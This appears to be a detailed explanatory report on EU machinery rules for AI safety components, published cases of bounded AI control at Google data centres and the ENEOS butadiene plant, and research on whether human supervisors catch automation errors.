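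Unions also worry about what counts as a safety component. Under the AI Act's new definition, a component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals, which explain the law, exclude systems intended solely for user assistance, convenience or better performance. A supplier might therefore be tempted to describe automatic braking on a forklift as "driver assistance". The definition offers some protection against this because it also covers any component whose failure endangers people. Ståhl and Romani fear that narrowing the definition further could exclude AI-supported braking.

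They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise one of the driver's colleagues and leaves no record of the reason. If the braking system were self-evolving, the Machinery Regulation would already require it to be able to record its safety decisions. Those records would help an authority investigate, but the driver or a safety representative would not be entitled to them. If the model were static, the one-year record might not be required. The delegated act could fix this by requiring logs for static models too and giving the forklift's owner access to them.

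IBF Solutions, a consultancy, reports that industry groups had also asked to postpone the machinery law's own requirement for outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems, but dropped the request from a position paper published in March 2026 without giving a reason. ETUC had opposed any delay, arguing that companies that had not prepared since the rules were announced would not do so with more time. The rules in Annex I are therefore still due to apply from 20 January 2027.

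### Two machines under the same rules

In one hypothetical example, an AI on a packaging machine analyses motor vibration and displays messages such as "replace bearing within 30 days", but it cannot change the machine. In a second example, an AI keeps learning shorter paths for an arm that stacks castings. A conventional controller keeps the arm within its movement space, and a laser scanner stops it if a person comes too close.

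| Question | Packaging machine | Stacking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Can the AI act without approval? | No | Yes, within the defined task and movement space |
| Do the rules on self-evolving control systems apply? | Probably not, because the AI does not control the machine | Yes, because the AI keeps learning |
| Does the AI need outside assessment? | No | No, as long as the scanner and controller perform the safety functions |
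| Does the machine need a CE marking? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the 2028 AI requirements likely to apply? | No | Probably not, unless the AI becomes a safety component |

The packaging machine still has to meet the ordinary safety requirements, and its manufacturer must consider how people might misuse the display. If the display also reported on a brake's condition, technicians might stop inspecting the brake, just as the operator stopped looking into the robot cell. If the manufacturer could have foreseen this, labelling the display "for information only" in the manual may not be enough. The manufacturer could keep a fixed inspection interval that the AI cannot extend, or fit a conventional device that detects brake wear.

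The AI Act also requires companies that use AI, such as this factory, to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, although they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. For the packaging machine, this could mean teaching technicians how often the AI raises false alarms and how to check a bearing without it.

The stacking robot's manufacturer has more to do. It must assess the paths the AI might learn, block any that would be hazardous, and give technicians a way to correct the robot. The robot must also communicate its planned actions in a way that operators understand, for example by projecting its next movement onto the floor. A person does not need to approve each path, and the manufacturer can probably assess the robot without a notified body.

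But if the manufacturer shrinks the scanner's zone and relies on the AI to slow the arm near people, the learning system performs a safety function, and a notified body has to assess it. If the manufacturer froze the model before sale to avoid this assessment, it would have to argue that a static model is not self-evolving. It would still have to show that an error in the network could not lead to a hazardous situation.

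## Two plants that gave AI control: Google data centres and ENEOS Materials

The EU's machinery rules let an AI act without approval inside set limits, and some plants have worked this way for years. Google put an AI in control of the cooling at several data centres in 2018, and a chemical plant in Japan has let one move two valves on a distillation column since 2022. Both systems use bounded closed-loop control, which an advisory-only rule that restricts write access would have forbidden. They are the strongest published cases against applying such a rule to every process. However, almost all the evidence comes from the companies that developed or use the systems, and nobody has published an independent trial of either.

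### Google's move from advice to control

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which a data centre removes with pumps, chillers and cooling towers. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for this equipment. Data centre managers decided whether to carry out each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). DeepMind said the system had cut Google's cooling bill by 40 per cent.

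Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that Google's operators learned from the AI's recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load across more equipment, but found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether the AI could achieve similar savings without manual work, so Google replaced the recommendations with a system that controls the cooling directly. That system makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. If an operator spent one minute approving each decision, this would take nearly five hours a day at every site.

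Every five minutes, the AI receives readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The AI discards combinations that would break the operators' safety constraints or whose outcome it cannot predict with enough confidence, then chooses the remaining one that should use the least energy. The AI runs in Google's cloud and sends its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a second set of constraints before changing anything. An error in the cloud software can therefore push a setting past the local limits only if the local check also fails.

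Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, including the confidence test and the double check. Monitoring software also moves the cooling gradually to a neutral state if the AI breaks a constraint. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and the cooling then runs on the site's conventional rules.

When direct control began, the data centres used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than before. Nine months later, the saving was around 30 per cent. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. But they compare the AI with past performance, so changes in weather, server load or equipment could explain part of the saving.

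The 30 per cent saving is also smaller than the one DeepMind reported for the advisory system. Google had confined the AI to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. The two figures may not use the same baseline, and they do not show that control saved more energy than advice. The clearer benefit was that operators no longer had to make every change themselves.

### A stricter trial in two other buildings

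Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls, to adapt Google's method to two sites. One was a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each changeover and compared the two controllers during hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

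The AI used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. This is better evidence than Google's before-and-after comparison, especially as Trane had tuned its own controller for the trial. But the researchers all worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane. They also ran the trials between the warm and cool seasons, and the AI saved less when temperatures and demand were high.

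Before the trials, the building managers had to write down every limit the AI should stay within, more precisely than they had ever needed to. The final list had 59 limits on the settings the AI could choose and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. The AI could always obey the limits on settings by checking each setting before sending it. It could not guarantee that sensor readings would stay within their limits, because the water temperature in 15 minutes, for example, also depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building. In the published results from one site, the AI kept to the sensor limits most of the time, about as well as the conventional controller.

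Some of the limits contradicted each other, leaving no permitted setting, and the AI then handed control back to Trane's rules. It was also switched off if it broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, and Trane's staff had to switch it back on by hand.

An early version of the model predicted energy use well but ignored the settings it was supposed to choose. The conventional controller had rarely varied some of these settings, so the model had learned to rely on other readings, such as the weather. Luo and colleagues discovered this by changing one setting at a time, such as the number of chillers running, and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. The model's average prediction error alone would not have revealed the problem.

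The researchers retrained the model every day, and in 5 per cent of its decisions it tried a promising setting whose effect was uncertain. That is tolerable in a chilled-water system with limits on every setting, but the EU's draft rule for medicines would exclude a model that changes during use from any critical application.

### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. The plant tries to heat the column with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible, while keeping the liquid in it at a steady level. If the level swings, the butadiene may be less pure. Rain or snow can upset the balance by suddenly cooling the air around the column.

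Conventional controllers could not manage all of this. The plant had tried PID loops and advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model of the plant to set the loops' targets. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators still had to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The article covers a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage.

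Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, started the project in August 2020 with the plant, which then belonged to the chemical company JSR. The AI learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) on a simulator of the column, so a bad valve movement could not spoil any butadiene.

According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then tested the AI on past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and afterwards on live data. They checked that the process would stay stable, that the product would stay within specification, and that veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions. For six months the AI was purely advisory, and operators reviewed its proposals and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. Sakura says this review reduced risk and helped operators to understand the model.

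On 17 January 2022, the AI began to move the valves itself. Fixed rules limited what it could do, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. The control system also worked with separate equipment for emergency shutdown and fire protection. Operators could stop the AI and return to normal operation. The AI "was never the only safety barrier", according to Sakura. The companies do not say whether the emergency shutdown had its own level sensor, which it would need to protect the column if a faulty sensor gave the AI wrong readings.

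The AI ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. However, in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. If the operators believed they needed permission, they lacked some of the authority that a qualified supervisor should have.

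After nearly a year of further operation, ENEOS Materials formally adopted the AI in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI had coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C and had used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. According to a footnote to the announcement, the 40 per cent refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not to the plant's total steam use.

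### What four years of operation can prove

By the time of Sakura's talk in 2026, the AI had been in routine use for more than four years without any problems caused by the model. One of the plant's staff had earlier called it "100%" reliable.

The formula from the robot cell example gives a more cautious estimate. If the AI had run for four years, or about 35,000 hours, without a dangerous failure, the plant could be 95 per cent confident that such failures occur less than once every 16 months or so. That upper bound on the failure rate is 86 times the SIL 2 limit. However, the plant doesn't need the AI to reach SIL 2, because other equipment performs the safety functions.

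Those hours also cover more than one model. In 2023, Yokogawa claimed that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But its later account describes a new version with "even higher stability" that went into use after the scheduled shutdown in spring 2022. If both statements refer to that shutdown, the 2023 claim is doubtful. The staff were also working on another version, intended to hold the level within 2 per cent of its target instead of 5.

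### Two more recent deployments

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports peer-reviewed results from a commercial data centre in China. The AI controlled the fans and cold-water valves of the air-cooling units in two server rooms for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. It learned only from records of past operation, without a simulator or experiments on the live equipment.

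The data centre's operator first let the AI control four of the cooling units in a room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. The air entering the servers never exceeded the safety limit. The cooling units used 14 to 21 per cent less energy for each kilowatt-hour the servers used than they did under conventional PID control. Much of the saving probably came from slower fans. A fan's power varies with the cube of its speed, so running it 10 per cent slower cuts its power by 27 per cent.

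The savings may be smaller than they appear. The AI tended to open the cold-water valves a little further, which can make the chillers elsewhere in the building use more power, and the figures leave that power out. The highest savings, of 20 and 21 per cent, also come from comparing a few days in October and November with two days in May. In a fairer comparison, the AI controlled four units for two weeks and conventional control ran the same units for the next two. The AI was more efficient at every level of server load. It saved about 5 kW in a room whose servers drew more than 550 kW.

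The trial was peer-reviewed but not independent. The company Global Data Solutions helped fund the research, supported the experiments and employs four of the co-authors.

Zhan and colleagues also compared learning methods on a small test system with 22 servers. Some of the other methods saved energy by letting the air get too warm. Because the controllers behaved differently while doing the same job with the same equipment, a plant that has approved one learned controller still has to test the next.

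The second deployment is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several reinforcement-learning controllers run the process that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial reductions of 10 to 15 per cent in the use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases), and of about 5 per cent in electricity use. The evaluation was still under way when these results were reported.

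*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a research review, reports that some learned controllers have performed worse in the field when conditions changed, and that simplified assumptions can make simulation results look too good. Companies also have little reason to announce a controller they switched off, so published cases probably overstate how often AI control succeeds.

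### How late or uneven adjustments cause harm

People make mistakes in routine control too. One adjustment every 15 minutes is about 35,000 a year. If the operators at Yokkaichi had got one in a thousand wrong, they would have made about 35 bad adjustments a year. Plant staff also say that the AI can operate both valves at the same time, which a person cannot do.

Waiting for approval can create a further problem, because a correction that was right when the AI proposed it may be wrong by the time someone accepts it. Suppose the liquid in a column is 4 per cent above its target, and each correction removes exactly the error that the AI measured. With a current reading, the level returns to its target in one round. If approval takes a whole round, each correction responds to the previous reading. The error *e* in the next round is then:

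*e*ₖ₊₁ = *e*ₖ − *e*ₖ₋₁

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with immediate corrections (%) | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error with late corrections (%) | +4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | +4 |

Late corrections keep the level swinging above and below the target, even though the AI calculated each one accurately. Smaller corrections would settle the level, but more slowly. An experienced operator would avoid the swing by waiting to see the effect of each change before making another, but this also leaves the level wrong for longer.

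In a distillation column, a swing like this mainly reduces purity and wastes steam. In a process that can overheat, a similar swing could trip the protection system or, if that failed, injure someone. An advisory-only rule may therefore make such a process more dangerous if the AI's proposals are good and approval is slow.

There is little direct evidence that AI control has made any plant safer. Yokogawa claims that ending manual inputs at Yokkaichi helped prevent human error, reduced stress and improved safety. The claim is plausible, but the company gives no count of errors, alarms or near misses before and after the change. The measured benefits at both ENEOS and Google are in energy and workload.

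### Trained controllers and LLM agents

The controllers in these plants are very different from an LLM agent, although companies and journalists may call both "agents". In reinforcement learning, an agent is any program that chooses actions and learns from the results, and Gamble and Gao used the word this way in 2018. *Yokogawa implements agentic AI for Aramco* (Payne, 2025) calls the Fadhili controllers "agentic AI", a phrase that many readers now associate with LLMs. Yokogawa describes them as reinforcement-learning controllers trained on a simulator of the plant.

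*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because they may use predictive control, in which a model forecasts the effect of each option and a separate calculation picks the best. Luo and colleagues, however, describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's. The distinction does not matter for a rule on write access, because either kind of program changes the settings itself.

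The AI that Luo and colleagues tested could set only 12 values, such as a chiller temperature between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C) and the number of pumps running. Software could compare up to 100,000 combinations in each cycle and reject any that broke a limit. An LLM, by contrast, can produce any text, so engineers would first have to restrict it to a similar list of commands. They would then need evidence that it chose well from the list, which the results from these plants don't provide.

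Engineers can gather such evidence cautiously in shadow mode, in which an AI receives live readings and calculates settings, but the software only records them. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for AI control of liquid cooling in data centres, includes this step in its deployment plan, after tests on a simulator and a small physical system. Because the settings are never applied, shadow mode cannot harm the plant, but it also cannot show how the plant would have responded to them.

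A company could therefore reasonably let a purpose-trained controller run a cooling system within limits while denying LLMs all write access. This rule would restrict both the type of model and its permissions.

### Would the same conditions hold on a press line?

Cooling systems and distillation columns suit bounded AI control partly because they change slowly enough for people or software to catch many mistakes before damage occurs. It also helps that sensors can measure the variables that must stay within limits, such as temperature and liquid level. If needed, the plant can return to an older control method, and equipment separate from the AI prevents accidents.

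A fast press line is a harder case. In an invented example, a press stamps 30 car door panels a minute, and an AI sets the force that holds the edge of each metal sheet. The panel wrinkles if the force is too low and tears if it is too high.

Speed is the first difficulty. This press would make 150 panels during one of Google's five-minute cycles, or one every two seconds. A small model on a local controller could decide between strokes, but no person could approve each change in that time. The operator's stop button would also be less useful. If the operator took 20 seconds to notice a wrinkle and stop the press, it would make ten bad panels. The company might accept that loss, but a bad setting could also crack an expensive die in a single stroke.

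Sensors can measure the force in every stroke, but not necessarily the quality of the panel. If inspectors found a hairline crack an hour later, the press would have made 1,800 more panels by then, perhaps all with the same fault. The AI could have stayed within its force limits throughout, just as the furnace AI could stay within its temperature limits and produce soft gears. A camera that inspected each panel and could detect such cracks would reduce this risk.

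The fallback would be easier to arrange. A press has to finish or stop its stroke before changing over, whereas a cooling system can change over gradually. A conventional controller could then restore the last force that produced good panels, and the factory could test this for every type of panel. This might be a better fallback than the one for the column at Yokkaichi, where someone has to adjust two valves by hand to return to normal operation. Operators who have not done so for four years may be out of practice, so the plant would be wise to schedule regular shifts without the AI.

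Independent protection could also work on the press. A light curtain and a separate safety circuit would stop the press if someone reached in, whatever force the AI had chosen. The AI must not be able to change the speed of the press, because a faster press may take longer to stop. An overload device could also protect the die if it acted quickly enough.

The company could avoid most of the remaining difficulties by letting the AI change the force only between batches. If each batch had 600 panels, the AI would make one decision every 20 minutes, and staff could inspect the first few panels before running the rest. But an operator would then have time to approve each change, so the company would lose very little by keeping the AI advisory on this line.

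## Whether supervisors catch errors: Milford Haven and control-room experiments

An operator who approves each new press setting between batches adds protection only by noticing when the AI's proposal is wrong. Every advisory rule relies on supervisors to catch such errors. Accidents and experiments suggest that people miss a substantial share of them, and that the design of their work affects how many they catch.

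### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people, none of them seriously. The plant had a computerised control system but no AI, and its trained operators worked for about five hours without finding the fault that led to the accident.

A lightning storm that morning had started a fire and disturbed several units. The operators kept one of these running, a cracking unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. A control valve on one of its columns was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid flowed into the column and could not leave, so the pressure rose and relief valves released the excess into the flare system, which burns unwanted gas. A drum in the flare system filled with liquid, and its corroded outlet pipe then broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and caught fire.

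HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* attributes the accident partly to poor maintenance of equipment and instruments and to a plant modification whose possible consequences nobody had assessed. The control screens did not give operators the overview of the process they needed, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

There were 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to HSE's full 1997 investigation report. If an operator needed ten seconds to read an alarm and decide what to do, one person would need 46 minutes to handle them all, and two people sharing the work would need 23 minutes. Most of the plant's alarms also had the same high priority, so the important ones did not stand out.

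HSE recommended screens that summarise how much material enters and leaves each part of the process. If 50 tonnes an hour flow into a column and 30 flow out, 20 tonnes are accumulating every hour, whatever the valve indicator shows. HSE also wanted operators to be able to do this calculation themselves and to have clear guidance on when to shut down. It said that safety-critical alarms should look different from the rest, and that there should be no more alarms than a person can monitor. It also said that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator responding to an alarm from the control system.

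The case shows how a false reading can mislead qualified people. An AI that received the same "open" signal would probably have based its recommendations on it, and operators who checked those recommendations against the same screen would have found no discrepancy. The case cannot show how often operators accept bad advice, because nobody was advising them. It is also a single accident, and investigators rarely write reports when operators find a stuck valve in time.

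### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why such supervision is hard. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Watching and taking over are both harder for someone who no longer controls the process every day.

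Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years only watching may control the process like a beginner. Taking over is also harder because something has usually gone wrong by then and the process needs unusual actions.

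Supervisors also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to respond suddenly to a failure does not have that time and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge, citing research from 1950, states that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on something that rarely changes. Having the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automatic system may also hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until it can no longer do so. For instance, if the furnace AI kept raising the setpoint to compensate for a failing burner, the temperature would look normal until the setpoint reached its limit.

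A more basic objection to asking people to check a computer is that if a company installs an AI because it can weigh more information than a person, the person cannot repeat its reasoning in real time. Bainbridge thinks the operator can at most judge whether a decision seems acceptable. For a closer check, the computer would have to use methods a person can follow, at a speed a person can match, even if another method worked better.

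An advisory rule avoids part of this problem, because the operator still makes every change. A furnace operator who types in setpoints remembers how to enter them but may forget how to work out the right ones. Bainbridge warns that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly and with less coordination than people who plan the actions themselves, and get no practice in thinking the problem through.

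Her paper is an argument based on earlier studies, not an experiment, and control systems have improved greatly since 1983. In 2012, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* used case studies from three fields to assess whether her points still applied. It found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Unlike accident reports, experiments can measure how often supervisors catch errors, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had university students fly a simple simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Some students also had a computer aid, which was usually right, that told them when a gauge needed attention and what to do. The gauges were always accurate.

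When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for students without an aid. Missing an event because the aid didn't report it is called an omission error. When the aid recommended a wrong action, the students followed it in roughly two-thirds of cases, even though the gauges contradicted it. This is called a commission error.

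The task in Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) was closer to plant work. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. They could open other displays to check each diagnosis, and the researchers recorded which ones they opened. The students generally checked less than they needed to. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, about a fifth followed it, and these tended to be those who had checked least.

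The difference between two-thirds and one-fifth is a reason not to apply either figure to a factory. The two studies used different tasks, aids and training. Both groups were students, who lacked a working operator's knowledge of the process but may also have had less reason to trust the aid than someone who had seen it succeed for years.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a more recent experiment in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The AI's suggestion box showed the probable root cause of a predicted failure, sometimes before any alarm sounded, and a short version of the procedure to follow. Participants who agreed with the suggestion acknowledged it and carried out the steps themselves, so the AI's role was advisory. Other participants worked without AI and had to find the right procedure on the screen.

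Ninety-two volunteers, apparently mostly students, worked in four equal groups, and each group dealt with three safety-related events. Two groups used paper procedures, one with alarms sorted by priority and one without. The third had procedures on screen, and the fourth had the AI as well. The researchers measured workload and stress with questionnaires, eye tracking and recordings of brain activity.

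In the control-room experiments, researchers found that the AI could improve performance and reduce mental workload, but that participants who came to depend on it might understand less of what was happening in the plant. An advisory system could therefore make ordinary faults easier to handle while leaving operators less prepared for a fault that the AI misdiagnoses. But comparing people with and without AI support does not show what share of wrong recommendations operators would reject. Plant managers would need that figure before relying on operators to catch the AI's errors.

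It is partly unclear whether results from novices apply to professionals. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes three large experiments in which novices carried out common control-room tasks. A fourth experiment, with formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator, further supported the findings. This result is encouraging for research with students, but carrying out a standard task is different from deciding whether advice is wrong.

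Experience may not protect people against automation bias. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cites evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear power that experts who use a highly accurate system check its output less, consider fewer explanations and become less likely to notice when it fails. Stein, who works on nuclear energy at the Breakthrough Institute, a US think tank, writes mainly about engineers who review safety documents. AI is still uncommon in that work, so there is little direct evidence from practice.

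### How many errors get through

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 of them are wrong. A supervisor who catches 90 per cent of the errors lets one through, while a supervisor who catches 50 per cent lets five through. If the supervisor followed wrong advice as often as the students in Skitka and colleagues' study did, between six and seven would get through.

A more accurate AI does not necessarily reduce the number of errors that get past the supervisor. Suppose a new version makes two errors in 1,000 recommendations instead of ten, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only half of them instead of nine in ten. One error still gets through, as before, so the plant is no safer, although the supervisor now has less reason to doubt the AI's recommendations.

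Supervisors may become less effective as errors get rarer even if they stay alert. In an invented example, an unusual sensor reading accompanies 60 per cent of the furnace AI's wrong recommendations and 2 per cent of its correct ones:

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Wrong, with unusual reading | Correct, with unusual reading | Chance that an unusual reading means an error |
|---|---|---|---|
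| 10 | 6 | About 20 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.6 | About 20 | 3% |

With one error per 1,000, an operator has to investigate more than 30 unusual readings to find each error, because most are false alarms, as in the earlier maintenance example. An operator who stops investigating after so many false alarms is acting reasonably, but will miss the next real error.

Rare errors also give the operator little practice. If the furnace AI makes a mistake about every ten days and four operators share the work equally, each of them encounters one about every 40 days. They may not learn from it, since an operator who accepts a wrong setpoint often never finds out it was wrong.

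### The European clause on lengthy concentration

EU law reflects people's difficulty with prolonged monitoring. Section 1.1.6 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep operators' fatigue and stress to a minimum, taking into account principles that include "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". The same annex requires them to limit the need for operators to intervene.

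The clause has an equivalent in the earlier 2006 directive. The European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the essential health and safety requirements* (2015), which explains that wording, puts the start of the decline in vigilance at about 30 minutes, close to Bainbridge's figure. People detect signals better when the signals are frequent and distinct and when they get feedback on their performance. Someone supervising a good AI works under the opposite conditions, because errors are rare, may look like correct advice, and often produce no feedback.

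This is in tension with any rule that relies on continuous human supervision. A company that had doubts about its AI could tell an operator to watch it for the whole shift, but a machine that needed constant watching would be hard to reconcile with section 1.1.6. The clause allows human oversight, and it governs the design of machines rather than a factory's shift plans. Its main effect is to make constant watching a poor basis for a safety case.

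Requiring approval for each change means the operator makes a series of decisions instead of watching, which is an improvement if there are few decisions. But another principle in section 1.1.6 is to avoid a work rate that the machine determines. If an AI produces a proposal every minute and each one expires when the next arrives, the machine sets the operator's pace, and the approval bottleneck is a design problem as well as a staffing problem.

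Section 1.2.1 goes further, requiring control systems to be built so that reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation do not lead to hazardous situations. After decades of research on automation bias, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that it could not foresee an operator accepting a bad recommendation. If accepting one could injure someone, the machine needs another safeguard, such as the furnace's separate gas limiter.

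A plant can reduce the tension by having a device monitor the readings and leaving the decision to a person. Fixed logic compares the readings continuously and sounds an alarm when they disagree, as Bainbridge recommended for rare abnormalities. The operator does other work until the alarm sounds. If a process needs a person to watch it continuously, two people could alternate every half hour and do more active work in between. The Commission similarly advises varying the tasks.

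### Independent measurements and first judgements

An independent measurement has the clearest rationale of the available remedies. Suppose that four of the ten wrong recommendations come from a faulty sensor and six from mistakes in the model. An operator who checks the advice against the same sensor may catch 90 per cent of the model's mistakes but none of the four sensor errors, so between four and five errors get through. With a separate instrument, the operator could catch 90 per cent of all ten, and one would get through.

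At Milford Haven, comparing the flows in and out of the column could have exposed the false valve signal. This is evidence from one accident, and an extra instrument helps only if somebody reads it. A plant can automate the comparison for a few critical quantities and withhold a recommendation when two sensors disagree. For other recommendations, it can require the operator to enter the second sensor's reading before the "accept" button works. Someone in a hurry could still type a plausible number, so an instrument that sends its reading directly is more reliable.

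Another remedy is to have operators make their own judgement before they see the AI's. Stein argues that routinely seeing the AI's output first changes how people review it, and that the change is gradual and hard for them to notice. An operator who has already estimated 850 °C is more likely to question a recommendation of 862 °C than one who sees only the recommendation. The plant can also record both numbers to track how often the operator and the AI disagree.

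However, this takes at least as long as working without the AI. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then also had to check the computer. If each estimate took three minutes, estimates for 100 recommendations a day would take five hours. Estimates for a random ten would take half an hour and still keep the operator in practice. The operator should not know in advance which ten, or they may think carefully only about those.

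First judgements also help with omission errors, which an approval step cannot catch because there is nothing to approve. If the AI makes no recommendation about a furnace that is drifting from its target, an operator who waits for advice will do nothing. Making estimates at fixed times, whether or not the AI has proposed anything, gives that operator a reason to check the furnace.

### Planted errors and activity logs

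Planted errors, like the known defective tablets mixed into an inspector's work, let a plant measure how many mistakes its operators catch. Without them, the plant knows about the mistakes that operators rejected but may never discover the ones they accepted. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If operators catch 18 of 20 planted errors (90 per cent), the plant can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is above about 72 per cent.

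The experiment by Bahner and colleagues supports using planted errors in training. Some participants experienced failures of the diagnostic aid while learning to use it, and the others only heard that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards. The training reduced the risk of misplaced trust but did not eliminate it, and a laboratory session cannot show whether the effect would last through a year of accurate advice.

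On a live plant, the method may lead operators to reject good advice. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the rate of computer failure to keep operators alert, because they will stop trusting the system. If an AI makes 20 real errors in 2,000 recommendations and the plant adds 20 deliberate ones, operators see errors twice as often.

The second drawback is that a planted error could reach the furnace. If the software sends accepted setpoints to the PLC, it can withhold a planted one and tell the operator that it was a test. If the operator types the value into the control screen, the software cannot block it. Live testing is therefore more dangerous under the stricter form of advisory use, in which the AI has no write access. Sites that work this way would do better to plant errors on a simulator, or in recommendations about past events that can no longer affect production.

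Operators may not want to wear eye trackers or electrode caps every day, so *Managing the unexpected* (2025) examines whether a plant could predict correct responses to alarms from data its control system already records, including operators' actions on the screen. The study uses data from the same type of formaldehyde simulator.

A plant could use similar records to see how long an operator spent on each recommendation and whether they opened the relevant trend first. Records that predict how an operator responds to an alarm may not predict whether they will reject bad advice, so the plant would have to test this. Operators who know that the system counts their clicks may also open a trend without reading it, much as Bainbridge's operators copied numbers into a log. The records are more useful for finding an impossible workload than for ranking employees.

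### Manual practice and limits on alarms

For operators who may have to take over, Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift. If that is impractical, they need a simulator. A very simple one can teach the basic behavior of the process, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Simulators can't cover faults that nobody has imagined, so she recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems rather than only fixed responses. She concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

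The evidence that skills fade is stronger than the evidence for any particular practice schedule. Practice on the live process may make production less efficient while a person is learning. A plant could begin with one manual period per operator per month, during stable conditions, and measure how well each person holds the process on target. If performance is still declining, the interval is too long. For an advisory system, the equivalent exercise is to switch off the recommendations and let the operator decide.

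Limits on alarms relate most directly to Milford Haven. EEMUA 191, a British industry guide to alarm systems, suggests a target of no more than about ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. At Milford Haven, alarms came about 25 times as fast in the final 11 minutes. Meeting the target would give an operator about a minute for each alarm instead of a few seconds, though it would not guarantee a correct response.

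AI advice should count towards this limit, because recommendations take up the same attention as alarms. If a disturbance triggers eight alarms and the AI adds 30 suggestions, the operator has 38 messages to deal with. An AI could help by grouping alarms that have a common cause, but it could then hide the one that mattered. To prevent this, a plant can keep a short list of safety-critical alarms that always appear on a separate display, which the AI has no permission to change.
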